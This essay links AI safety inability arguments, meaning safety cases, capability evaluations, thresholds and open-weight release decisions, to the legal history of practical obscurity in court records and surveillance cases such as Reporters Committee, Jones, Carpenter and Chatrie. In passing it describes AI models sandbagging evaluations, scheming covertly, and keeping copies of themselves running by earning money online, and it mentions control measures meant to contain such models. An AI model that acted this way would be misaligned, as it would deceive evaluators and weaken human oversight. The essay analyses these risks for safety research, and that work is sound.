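# Inability arguments in AI safety, and what the loss of practical obscurity implies for them

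## Practical obscurity, safety cases and inability arguments

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. AI developers rely on such arguments when they decide which models to release. Privacy law in the United States once relied on a comparable protection. Many records about private people were open to the public but did limited harm because they were hard to reach.

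A criminal court file on paper, in a courthouse several hours' drive away, was protected by practical obscurity. Anyone could read it, but almost nobody did, because a reader had to know that the file existed, work out which county held it and make the trip. The AI example is gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run or alter it on their own machines. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model further, as an attacker might, to find out how dangerous it could become. For biology, OpenAI gave it tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had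 already placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the tests, these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The court file was open to the public, and OpenAI had released the model's weights and could not recall them. In both cases, the only barrier to misuse was that it was difficult.

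### Practical obscurity and friction

Practical obscurity is the protection that information has when it is lawful to access but takes great effort to find or compile. The phrase became established in American law through a 1989 case about an FBI criminal-history file. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted it from the government's side and contrasted a "diligent search of courthouse files" with a computerized summary held in one place. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary lists the barriers that protected such information: travel to see the record, the passage of time, and the limits of indexing. Indexing matters as much as distance, because someone who has only a name cannot practically find a file that a clerk has listed only by case number.

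"Practical obscurity" refers to both a fact and a legal claim. The fact is that scattered paper records were hard to use. Schulz describes the legal claim in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, an encyclopedia entry on the 1989 case. It holds that criminal court records can be so hard to locate that the law should recognize a person's privacy interest in keeping the collected details from public disclosure. A court can continue to recognize that interest after the records become easy to find.

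Friction is the more general term for the time, money, skill or travel that an action requires, whether or not anyone intended it to. Criminal records, for example, were spread across county offices because that was where the courts were, not to shield defendants. This kind of friction is a latent constraint, a by-product of the state of technology, whereas people deliberately create and maintain designed constraints such as fences and access rules. Latent friction can also disappear while the information stays the same. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that identifies pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News from their posts, which would take a human investigator hours. They conclude that the practical obscurity of such users "no longer holds".

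### Safety cases

An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope, and sketches what each might look like for a large language model. Its sample objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. The evidence might include test results, expert opinion on where the danger begins, and reports from outside red teams, which attack a system to find its faults.

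The scope, which is the easiest part to overlook, sets the conditions under which the argument is valid, such as who can use the model and through what interface. In the sketch, it also limits how long the case remains valid. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory, and must write a new case once actual improvement reaches that amount.

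The burden of proof lies with the developer. A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and a lack of bad news is not enough to show otherwise.

Safety cases come from heavy industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had previously assured safety by following rules about product design. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led critics to object that a company could follow every rule without examining whether its plant was safe. Safety cases require the company to address that question directly. They have since spread to defense, aerospace and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think well of them, and some critics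 argue that they give false assurance.

AI researchers began using safety cases in earnest in 2024, but Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, think they adopted only part of the method. They say an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. By contrast, AI developers mostly start the safety case once the model exists, and treat the model as safe because they can find nothing wrong with it. This criticism applies most strongly to inability arguments, where the main evidence is a failure to find a dangerous capability.

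### The four families of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four families, and most later work uses its names for them. It explains them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe even unguarded because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk. In a control argument, the robber could take the diamond if free but is in jail, just as an AI system might be able to cause harm without the monitoring and isolation around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but will not, perhaps because of a firm commitment to the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and trusts the manager's judgment that the diamond is safe, much as a regulator might one day accept the judgment of a credible AI advisor.

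An inability argument must show that the system is incapable of causing the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, including one where it runs on unmonitored servers with ample computing power, or one where the developer has published the weights and every restriction has been removed. The argument therefore cannot rely on filters or access rules, and a developer who needs them is making a control argument instead.

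An inability claim states that a system cannot do a given dangerous thing, under stated conditions and for a stated time. An inability argument is the part of a safety case that infers acceptable risk from one or more such claims. The argument can fail even if the claims are true, and Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how. The case concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. It argues that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, so the case concludes that it cannot cause severe harm that way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the first step, citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one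 faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The outage involved no stealth, only access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary checks. If harm on that scale needs no stealth, a model's lack of stealth does not rule it out, however well the tests have measured it.

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from dangerous-capability tests as practical and potentially strong. The strength of such an argument depends on the margin of safety, which is the gap between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the margin was enormous. Clymer and colleagues rate these arguments as weak in scalability, meaning that they do not extend to much more capable systems. For example, an AI able to automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough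 on the internet to keep copies of itself running.

They therefore expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness and finally on deference. Buhl and colleagues also thought inability arguments were unlikely to remain the main focus of safety cases. Two years later, the first part of that forecast looks sound, at least for the risk of misaligned AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows that a case against sabotage by AI systems may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and expects other kinds of evidence to be added as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then adds separate claims about how the models behave and about the measures that would limit the damage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable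 Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the Google DeepMind case so that it relies mainly on control measures, and finds good reason to drop the inability branch altogether.

### Capability evaluations and capability thresholds

The evidence for an inability claim comes mostly from capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can perform a specific, potentially dangerous task. Evaluators can't responsibly ask a model to help build a real biological weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safer test that stands in for the dangerous one. Clymer and colleagues suggest a set of questions on weapons development, with 50 percent correct answers as the threshold. To find out whether a model could survive on the internet by itself, an evaluator might check whether it can open an account on an online marketplace for paid tasks.

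One success on such a test shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean that the ability is missing, that the evaluators wrote poor prompts or gave the model the wrong tools, or that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss was an aggressive form of elicitation.

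Developers compare a model's score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their own policy or a law requires stronger protections. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve developers' policies that then existed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define tiers of risk, always including at least one that the model has not reached.

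The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed a model to be deployed on either of two arguments. The first, an inability argument, was that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The second, a control argument, was that the model had passed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place.

Developers seldom spell out an inability argument. They typically publish a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its test results, and Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards "arguably already make inability arguments". Low scores show only that this model fell short when tested in this way. A developer that releases the model on that basis, without the protections that a higher score would have triggered, is also committed to believing, whether or not the card mentions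 it, that the harm in question requires the ability tested and that the model will continue to fall short for as long as people can use it, whatever tools and training they add.

A safety case for one model can use two families of argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two different sets of safeguards. It places the model above the company's lower biological threshold, which concerns help with known weapons, and below the higher one, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic relies on safeguards for known weapons, but for new weapons it relies in part on what the model does badly, a judgment it holds "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same judgment about that model, because several of the earlier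 model's weaknesses had not improved. In November the company put Claude Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Open weights make the commitment harder to reverse, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that others have already copied. Some developers now compare their models with existing ones instead of arguing that they lack dangerous capabilities. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* defends the release of the company's Inkling models by arguing that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is easier to show than inability, but each new release can pass the comparison with earlier ones even as open models as a whole grow more capable. The British government's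 AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the most cyber-capable open model it had tested, released in June 2026, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

Anyone who makes the effort can get the courthouse file, whereas no amount of effort will draw out a capability that a model truly lacks. But when a model fails a test, it is not always clear whether it lacks the capability or whether more effort would draw it out. Nobody maintains either kind of difficulty, even when a safety argument rests on it. A misuse filter has engineers who can repair it, but no one has the job of keeping a model bad at biology. The reviewers of the Gemini case observed that the developer would be working to remove such inabilities, because situational awareness and some of the traits behind stealth also make a product more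 useful.

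## How public records lost the protection of being hard to reach

American law recognized practical obscurity as a privacy interest in 1989, when most court records were still on paper. Over the next thirty years, courts and police departments put their records online and companies copied them, which removed most of the effort of finding them. The 1989 ruling still protects FBI criminal histories, the kind of document it concerned, but much of the information in them is now free on government websites.

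### The request for Charles Medico's criminal record

The case began when Robert Schakne, a CBS reporter, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which campaigns for journalists' access to information, asked the FBI for the rap sheets of the Medico brothers. The Pennsylvania Crime Commission had described the family's company, Medico Industries, as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through an improper arrangement with a congressman, Daniel Flood. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, and the FBI compiles it from records sent in by police forces around the country. Schakne and the Committee made their request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records. They wanted only the entries that were already public at the police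 station or courthouse they came from.

They sued in 1979, and the litigation took ten years, according to a history of the case by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died, which left only Charles Medico's in dispute. A trial court sided with the FBI, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed, reasoning that the government could not claim privacy for a collection of records when each record was public at its source.

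In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), all nine Supreme Court Justices agreed that the FBI could withhold Medico's file, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the opinion for seven of them. FOIA exempts law-enforcement records if their release could reasonably be expected to cause an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy, so the Court had to decide whether Medico still had a privacy interest in facts that were already public.

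The Supreme Court held that a person has a privacy interest in his rap sheet, even if each entry is public, because the entries are hard to gather. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), which told federal agencies how to apply the ruling, reports the central step in the Court's reasoning. If the entries were really "freely available", nobody would need FOIA to get them. Without the rap sheet, a reader would have to search courthouses and police stations across the country, and the effort this took had kept the information from spreading. The Court concluded that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information".

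The Court weighed that privacy interest against the public's interest in disclosure, which it defined narrowly. It reasoned that FOIA exists to show how agencies do their work, and that one man's arrests would reveal little about that. The Justices accepted that the public had some interest in the criminal history of a person accused of improper dealings with a congressman, but said it was not the kind that FOIA serves. They then held that an agency may withhold any private citizen's rap sheet without weighing the circumstances in each case. The Department of Justice told agencies to apply the practical-obscurity standard whenever a requester argued that information was already public somewhere. It also told them to ignore who was asking and why.

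The ruling covered federal agencies answering FOIA requests. County courts were still free to publish their own files, and private companies were free to compile them. Within months, Harry Hammitt, a specialist in the statute, pointed out that a news organization could send reporters to courthouses and police stations around the country, put what they found into a computer and look up anyone by name without legally invading anyone's privacy (quoted in Davis, 2001, *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*). The Court had stopped the FBI from handing out its compilation, but in 1989 only the expense made it unlikely that anyone else would make one. That expense was what the legal scholar Harry Surden calls a latent constraint, and no court or agency was responsible for keeping it high.

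### From the clerk's counter to the data broker

Even at the courthouse, a person who wanted a paper file had to wait in line, fill out forms and pay for copies (Winn 2004, *Online Court Records*). Age also protected records, because old paper ended up in warehouses and was eventually thrown away. In 1971 California's highest court even let a man sue a magazine over a truthful account of his eleven-year-old conviction. Electronic files don't decay, and a company can combine filings from many courts into a profile of one person within minutes.

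Court files contain much that has little to do with how judges behave. Winn lists medical and employment records, tax returns, Social Security numbers and intimate details about families and victims. In *Revisiting the Open Court Principle in an Era of Online Publication*, a study of Canadian practice, Bailey and Burkell observe that family cases regularly include children's names and ages, home addresses and bank statements. A bank could not lawfully publish those statements itself. Many of the people described, including witnesses, jurors and victims of crimes such as sexual assault, never chose to go to court.

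Federal courts began to put their files online around the turn of the century. *The Courts and the Internet* (February 2001), a warning to lawyers, reported that bankruptcy files were already available to virtually anyone and that the other federal courts would soon follow. Congress had amended FOIA in 1996 to encourage agencies to use new technology to widen access. The E-Government Act of 2002 directed federal courts to provide access over the internet by 2004 and required the judiciary to write rules on privacy and security.

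In 1999 the staff of the federal courts' Administrative Office wrote a white paper that set out two approaches to electronic case files. The first, called "public is public", would apply the same rules to them as to paper files. The second would try to preserve the practical obscurity of paper. Judges, court staff and the parties would have remote access to the files they needed, while the general public would see a smaller set of documents online, mostly pleadings, briefs, orders and opinions. Anyone could still read the whole file at the clerk's office. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported at the time that by early 2001 the Administrative Office was asking for comments on four competing proposals for civil cases.

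A committee of judges chose "public is public" for civil and bankruptcy cases later that year. Winn reports that it did so because recreating the old obscurity was too complicated for the courts to take on. But the committee kept criminal files offline for the time being, excluded Social Security cases, and recommended that litigants partly remove identifiers such as birth dates and account numbers. Anyone who wanted more privacy had to ask a judge to seal a document, which is hard for someone without a lawyer and harder still for a witness who doesn't know what the file contains.

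Winn's objection to this decision applies beyond court records. The old balance between openness and privacy depended on both the rules and the effort it took to use them, so when that effort fell, the same rules produced a different balance.

States took different approaches to online access. In 2002, state court administrators published guidelines calling for the same access by computer as at the courthouse. A California court technology committee reached the opposite conclusion, according to a legal memorandum on the website of the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance. The committee found that unrestricted internet access would compromise privacy and could physically endanger some litigants, and its proposed rules treated remote access separately.

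Once records were online, copying them in bulk was easy. Agencies sold them to data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, and other companies used software to copy them page by page from public websites. The records ended up in background checks, "people search" services and galleries of police photographs. *Digitizing and Disclosing Personal Data* (Lageson, Webster and Sandoval, 2021) reports that state repositories held criminal records on about 110 million people, while one private company advertised 600 million records and another claimed more than two billion from over 1,400 jurisdictions. The companies' figures come from their marketing and include duplicates and outdated entries.

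Copying also made the loss hard to reverse. Under the First Amendment, anyone may republish a record that the government has released, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that publishers need not take down an accurate report of an arrest that the state later expunged. A court that restricts its own website does not remove the copies others have already made. The remaining protection is that someone has to connect scattered pieces of information to one person, and it is getting weaker because language-model agents can now do this with pseudonymous forum posts.

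### What two hundred government websites disclosed

Lageson and colleagues measured how much of this material came directly from governments. For each of the fifty states, they examined four websites: those of the police, the criminal courts, the prisons and the agency that compiles criminal histories. Where a state had no single site for its police or courts, they used the site for its most populous county. They searched for a single letter or, if a site required a surname, for Anderson, Smith or Perez, and recorded what they could see without paying or registering. Two of them coded the sites together and the third checked every result. The data are from late 2019.

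In 41 states the largest county published arrest records for free, and in 21 it also published booking photographs. Criminal court records were online in 41 states and free in 32 of them. Every state had a public list of its current prisoners, and 18 also listed people who had served their sentences and were no longer under supervision. More than half of the police sites with arrest records gave full birth dates, and almost a third of the free court sites gave defendants' full home addresses. Florida scored highest for the amount disclosed, with 21 on a scale from 0 to 25, and New Hampshire scored lowest, with 2.5.

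Lageson and colleagues combined these findings with official statistics to estimate that about 10.2 million arrest records, 4.6 million booking photographs and 14.7 million criminal court records become available for free each year. These figures are rough because the researchers assumed that a whole state follows the practice of its largest county, which probably has more money for a website than a rural one. They also counted records, so a person arrested three times in a year appears three times, and they relied on arrest data from 2014 and court data from 2010. But even if the true numbers were half as large, they would include millions of people's records each year, many of them about people whom no court has convicted.

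The closest equivalent to the file that Schakne wanted is a state's compiled history, which 22 states did not give to the general public. Of the 28 that did, only Minnesota provided it free. Thirty years after *Reporters Committee*, the compiled record was still hard to get, even though its parts were easy to find online.

This arrangement restricts access to the compiled history, which is the most reliable version of a criminal record because it shows how each case ended. The free sources often show an arrest but not that prosecutors dropped the charge, and an employer or landlord who won't pay for the official report will probably use them. The law may have left the people it was meant to help worse off, because their neighbors can see only the inaccurate records.

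### Redaction, delisting and deletion

Courts and legislatures have since replaced some of the lost protection with deliberate restrictions. National rules for the federal courts, in effect since December 1, 2007, require anyone who files a document to shorten Social Security and financial account numbers to their last four digits, reduce birth dates to the year, and give only a child's initials. This redaction makes identity theft harder, but it leaves in personal details such as an illness, a debt or an affair. It also depends on the filers, who may be careless or may be opponents of the person concerned.

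The same rules limit remote access in Social Security benefit appeals and immigration cases. The public can read the full electronic file at the courthouse, but people elsewhere can see only the list of filings and the judge's decisions. The white paper had proposed something close to this for civil cases in general. People still have to go to the courthouse for the full file in these cases because a rule requires it. Bailey and Burkell want Canadian courts to do something similar on a wider scale, by making personal information about parties and witnesses harder to reach again.

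In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a complaint by Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name led Google users to a 1998 newspaper notice about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. The Court held that people can require a search engine to delist such links, meaning to remove them from the results for their names, when the information is no longer relevant, even if the original page is lawful and stays online. The notice was still in the newspaper's archive, but readers now had to know where to look. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, includes a broader right to erasure. In 2019 the Court added that EU law does not require Google to delist results worldwide, so a search from outside Europe may still find them.

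The most ambitious measure against data brokers in the United States is California's Delete Act of 2023. Before it, residents who wanted their data deleted had to find and ask each broker separately, and the effort this took protected the brokers. The act lets residents send a single request to every registered broker. The state began accepting requests in January 2026, and the act gave brokers until August 1, 2026 to start processing them, after which they must check for new ones at least every 45 days. However, the act exempts information lawfully available from government records, so a broker that must delete a resident's shopping history can still keep an arrest record it copied from a sheriff's website.

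### Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie

Police surveillance became easier in much the same way, and here the Supreme Court responded through the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant from a judge to conduct a search. Whether something counts as a search often depends on whether people reasonably expect privacy from it. For a long time nobody had to ask whether people could expect privacy in their public movements, because following someone for weeks took teams of officers.

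In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that police could follow a car with the help of a radio beeper without this counting as a search. It added that different principles might apply if technology made far more sweeping surveillance possible. In 2005 investigators attached a GPS tracker to the car that Antoine Jones drove and recorded its movements for four weeks. When the case reached the Court in *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority ruled against the government on the narrow ground that attaching the device had intruded on property. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four Justices, argued instead that long surveillance before computers was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". People had therefore come to expect that the police would not, and mostly "simply could not", record every movement of a car, and this expectation was reasonable because the police had lacked the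 ability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also thought that such tracking threatened privacy, so five Justices held that view.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended it to records of which cell towers a phone had used. In 2011, police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of these records for a suspect. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, but the Court refused to apply it. The Court reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone, and that a phone leaves a trail wherever it goes. Police could retrieve that trail with "just the click of a button", including movements from before they suspected the person.

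The latest case is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. This one covered a 150-meter radius around the building. Google first provided anonymous data on 19 users, then more detailed data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

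The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Carpenter's phone company had logged his location about 101 times a day, in areas of up to four square miles. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that police could use Location History to reconstruct people's movements in any area "with no real effort". The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. The majority rejected the first argument because officers who can pick any two hours from a complete archive gain almost as much as they would by taking all of it. It rejected the second because Google had pressed users to enable the service without explaining how much it would record.

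The Court held only that the police had carried out a search, and it left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one. Justice Alito, who had written the argument about cost in *Jones*, dissented. He thought that Chatrie had chosen to share location data covering a short period with Google, and that the case hardly mattered any more because Google had stopped keeping Location History on its servers. The data now stays on users' phones, so Google has none to hand over under a warrant. That engineering decision had ended geofence searches of Location History before the Court ruled, but many other apps still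 send users' locations to the companies that run them.

### Whether the law restores the old balance

The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that judges respond to new technology by trying to restore the earlier balance between police power and privacy. When evidence becomes much easier for the government to obtain, they strengthen the protection. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020) notes that the Court also generally lowers the protection when evidence becomes much harder to obtain. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that Kerr, looking back on *Carpenter* and an earlier ruling on cell phone searches, now calls this approach the Court's "adopted methodology".

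*Chatrie* fits the theory well. The majority quoted an earlier decision on the need to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. It also compared Location History with what police could have done in an earlier age. One early critic objected that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's other decisions.

Kerr also argues that judges should wait before they adjust, because delay is important to getting the adjustment right. A court that rules too early may misjudge how people will use a technology, or write a rule for a device that soon disappears. But waiting can also do a lot of harm, as geofence warrants show. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the Court decided that these were searches, police had carried out thousands of them, and the good-faith rule means that most of the people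 affected have no remedy.

Other privacy scholars doubt that the law ever restores the original level of privacy. They point out that the legal test depends on what people expect, and people get used to being watched. People once thought security cameras highly invasive and now barely notice them. Each new camera or sensor takes away a little privacy, usually too little for a court or legislature to act on. When a larger intrusion prompts a ruling, judges measure it against expectations that have already fallen, so each adjustment leaves people with less privacy than the last.

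The evidence supports this objection in part. Contrary to what it would predict, the majority in *Chatrie* refused to treat a small intrusion as too minor to count, and did not accept that hundreds of millions of people had given up their privacy by turning on a feature. But the ruling restrained only the police. Before smartphones, no record of everybody's movements existed. Today companies can keep one, and the police can use it with a valid warrant. People have more privacy than if the government had won, but less than they had before the record existed. Similarly, redaction in court files protects the account number but leaves the rest of the document online.

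### The case against protecting obscurity

Many journalists and advocates of open government think the law should never have tried to preserve practical obscurity. Jane Kirtley, who led the Reporters Committee when the Supreme Court ruled on the Medico file, argues in *Don't cut off digital access to public information* (2025) that Americans in small towns could always read such records without giving a reason, and that "there was no expectation of privacy". In her view, digitization gave everyone else the access they had always been legally entitled to. She thinks the remedy for misuse of a record should be a legal claim against the person who misused it, and that fees, registration and different levels of access would only put up another barrier and weaken trust in the courts.

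In *Relativity*, Girdner (2025) opposes limiting access to court records in the name of "practical obscurity" and disputes that such limits preserve an older barrier. He writes for Courthouse News Service, whose reporters read new lawsuits every day. Under the paper system, he says, journalists could see a complaint as soon as it crossed the clerk's counter. He argues that "practical obscurity" became a slogan in state courts only after electronic filing arrived, and that officials used it as a pretext for new restrictions. Clerks held back new complaints until someone had redacted them, gave remote access only to lawyers and officials, and made the public come to the courthouse during limited hours. His company has spent almost two decades and millions of dollars fighting these practices.

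Davis reviewed more than 60 lower-court opinions that relied on *Reporters Committee* and concludes that the decision sharply reduced what the public could learn. FOIA had presumed that records were open, but after the decision, requesters had to prove that a document would directly reveal something about the government. One court demanded compelling evidence that the agency was breaking the law, which is difficult to produce without the documents. Davis also rejects the division between information about people and information about government. A contractor's criminal history reveals something about the officials who gave him contracts, and Medico's file might have helped to settle whether that had happened.

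These objections are strong when it comes to scrutiny of officials. The Court's narrow view of the public interest did shield agencies, and a rule against easy access affects investigative reporters as much as stalkers. The objections are weaker as a description of who uses the records. An analysis of 229,000 FOIA requests, cited by Lageson and colleagues, found that journalists made 7.6 percent of them and businesses 39 percent. As for expectations, nine in ten respondents to a 2001 survey preferred that state agencies not post criminal histories on the internet. Kirtley's preferred remedy, a legal claim against whoever misuses a record, is limited where the First Amendment protects republication.

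Girdner and Winn can both be right about the paper era, because how hard a record was to reach depended on who was searching. A reporter who stood at the same counter every morning could read a new lawsuit within minutes. A stranger in another state, who had a name but didn't know which county to try, might never have found it, so "inaccessible" was nearly true for that person. Whether obscurity was ever a right is a separate question. *Reporters Committee* interpreted an exemption in a statute, which Congress could amend, and gave Medico no claim against a newspaper that searched the records itself.

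### How long the law took

The table shows roughly how long the first major legal response took after each kind of friction fell. For the three Fourth Amendment cases, the delay runs from the surveillance at issue or, for geofences, from the first warrant that Google received. The other delays run from dates when a practice was already established, so some of the true delays are longer.

| Friction that fell | When | Legal response | Lag |
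|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting a federal courthouse to read a file | By February 2001, for bankruptcy cases | National redaction rules, December 2007 | Almost 7 years |
| Finding an old notice about a person | Late 1990s, with web search | EU delisting ruling, May 2014 | About 15 years |
| Compiling a profile from many sources | By 2004 | Processing of California deletion requests, August 2026 | At least 22 years |
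| Following a car for weeks | 2005 | *Jones*, January 2012 | About 6 years |
| Retracing a suspect's past movements | 2011 | *Carpenter*, June 2018 | About 7 years |
| Finding out who was near a crime scene | 2016 | *Chatrie*, June 2026 | About 10 years |
| Looking up arrests in a state's largest county | By late 2019, in 41 states | No national limit | Still open |

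## Telling what a model cannot do from what is merely expensive

The protection that public records lost came mostly from the time, effort and money it took to get them, such as a drive to the courthouse or days of an investigator's work. A claim that an AI model "cannot" do something dangerous sometimes also means only that the task is impractical. The model can do it, but it fails so often, uses so much computing or needs so much expert help that hardly anyone would bother. Whoever makes or reviews an inability claim has to check first whether it is of this kind, because such a claim stops being true when the task becomes practical, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

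### Latent and designed constraints

The distinction between inability and expense comes from Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*. He starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that people are restrained by law, markets, social norms and structure, meaning the physical and technical facts of the world. All four work by placing a burden on some conduct. A fine imposes that burden afterwards, if the police catch the offender, while a fence imposes it on the spot.

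Surden combines this with an old definition of a legal right, under which a person has a right against some conduct when other people have a duty to refrain from it. Under that definition, a physical obstacle that reliably prevents the conduct gives much the same protection without any law. Strangers can't see into a closed bag from across the street, so legislatures have not needed to forbid them from looking inside.

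His examples of designed constraints, which he calls "explicit", are a fence and an encryption algorithm. The closed bag depends on a latent constraint, as the secrecy of a person's DNA did in 2007. Hardly anyone could afford to sequence a stranger's DNA to learn which diseases that person was prone to, so lawmakers could leave the matter alone. He called that constraint fragile because the technology was changing so fast.

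Policymakers tend to miss latent constraints because these constraints, unlike a privacy statute, are not written down and can disappear without a vote. As long as unwanted conduct stays rare, officials have little reason to ask why. The lack of a law can then look like a decision to leave people unprotected, when nobody may have decided anything. Once a new technology removes the constraint, people lose as much protection as if the legislature had repealed a statute, but without a legislative debate.

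Surden explains why the loss is often sudden by comparing a speed limit with a car whose computer won't let it go faster than 100 miles an hour. Drivers can exceed a speed limit by a little or a lot, and the law can fine them accordingly. The computer stops every driver from going faster than 100 until someone disables it, and then it has no effect. Latent constraints are similar, since they prevent conduct almost entirely while they last. Elsewhere in the essay Surden describes the erosion as gradual. Both descriptions can be right if the effort a search takes falls gradually and the protection disappears suddenly. Searching may get easier for years with little visible effect, until it becomes worth the effort to a large number of people and many of them start doing it.

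To find these constraints in advance, Surden proposes looking at what a new technology makes easier or less expensive instead of trying to imagine every misuse. He asks what difficulty or expense the technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that difficulty or expense currently limits, and what else could limit that conduct without restricting other uses of the technology.

Surden tries the questions on RFID tags, small radio transmitters that shops can attach to goods. Every can of a given soda has the same barcode, so a discarded can doesn't reveal who bought it. An RFID tag can carry a number unique to one can, and a scanner can read it through the side of a briefcase. The tags make it easier to tell identical objects apart and to find out what is inside a closed container. Those two facts let Surden work out, before the tags were in wide use, which kinds of privacy were at risk. Lawmakers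 could then require encryption in the tags, so that a designed constraint would be in place when the latent one failed.

Surden adds a rule of thumb, "least constraint", under which society should respond to the loss of a practical obstacle by restraining only the conduct known to be harmful and allowing the rest. The reason is that such obstacles deter harmless uses along with harmful ones, as when records that were hard to obtain deterred historians as well as stalkers. The same applies to AI. A model that is bad at virology is useless to terrorists and vaccine laboratories alike, while a safeguard on a more capable model can at least be designed to distinguish between them.

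### When more of a harm becomes a different harm

Surden's questions help identify which conduct will become easy, but not how much damage it will do once many people engage in it. McKenna and Hartzog (2026) argue in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* that judges and lawmakers usually treat scale as multiplication, so that a thousand privacy violations do a thousand times as much harm as one. That is often right, but some activities have effects at high volume that they don't have at all at low volume, and then multiplication gives the wrong answer.

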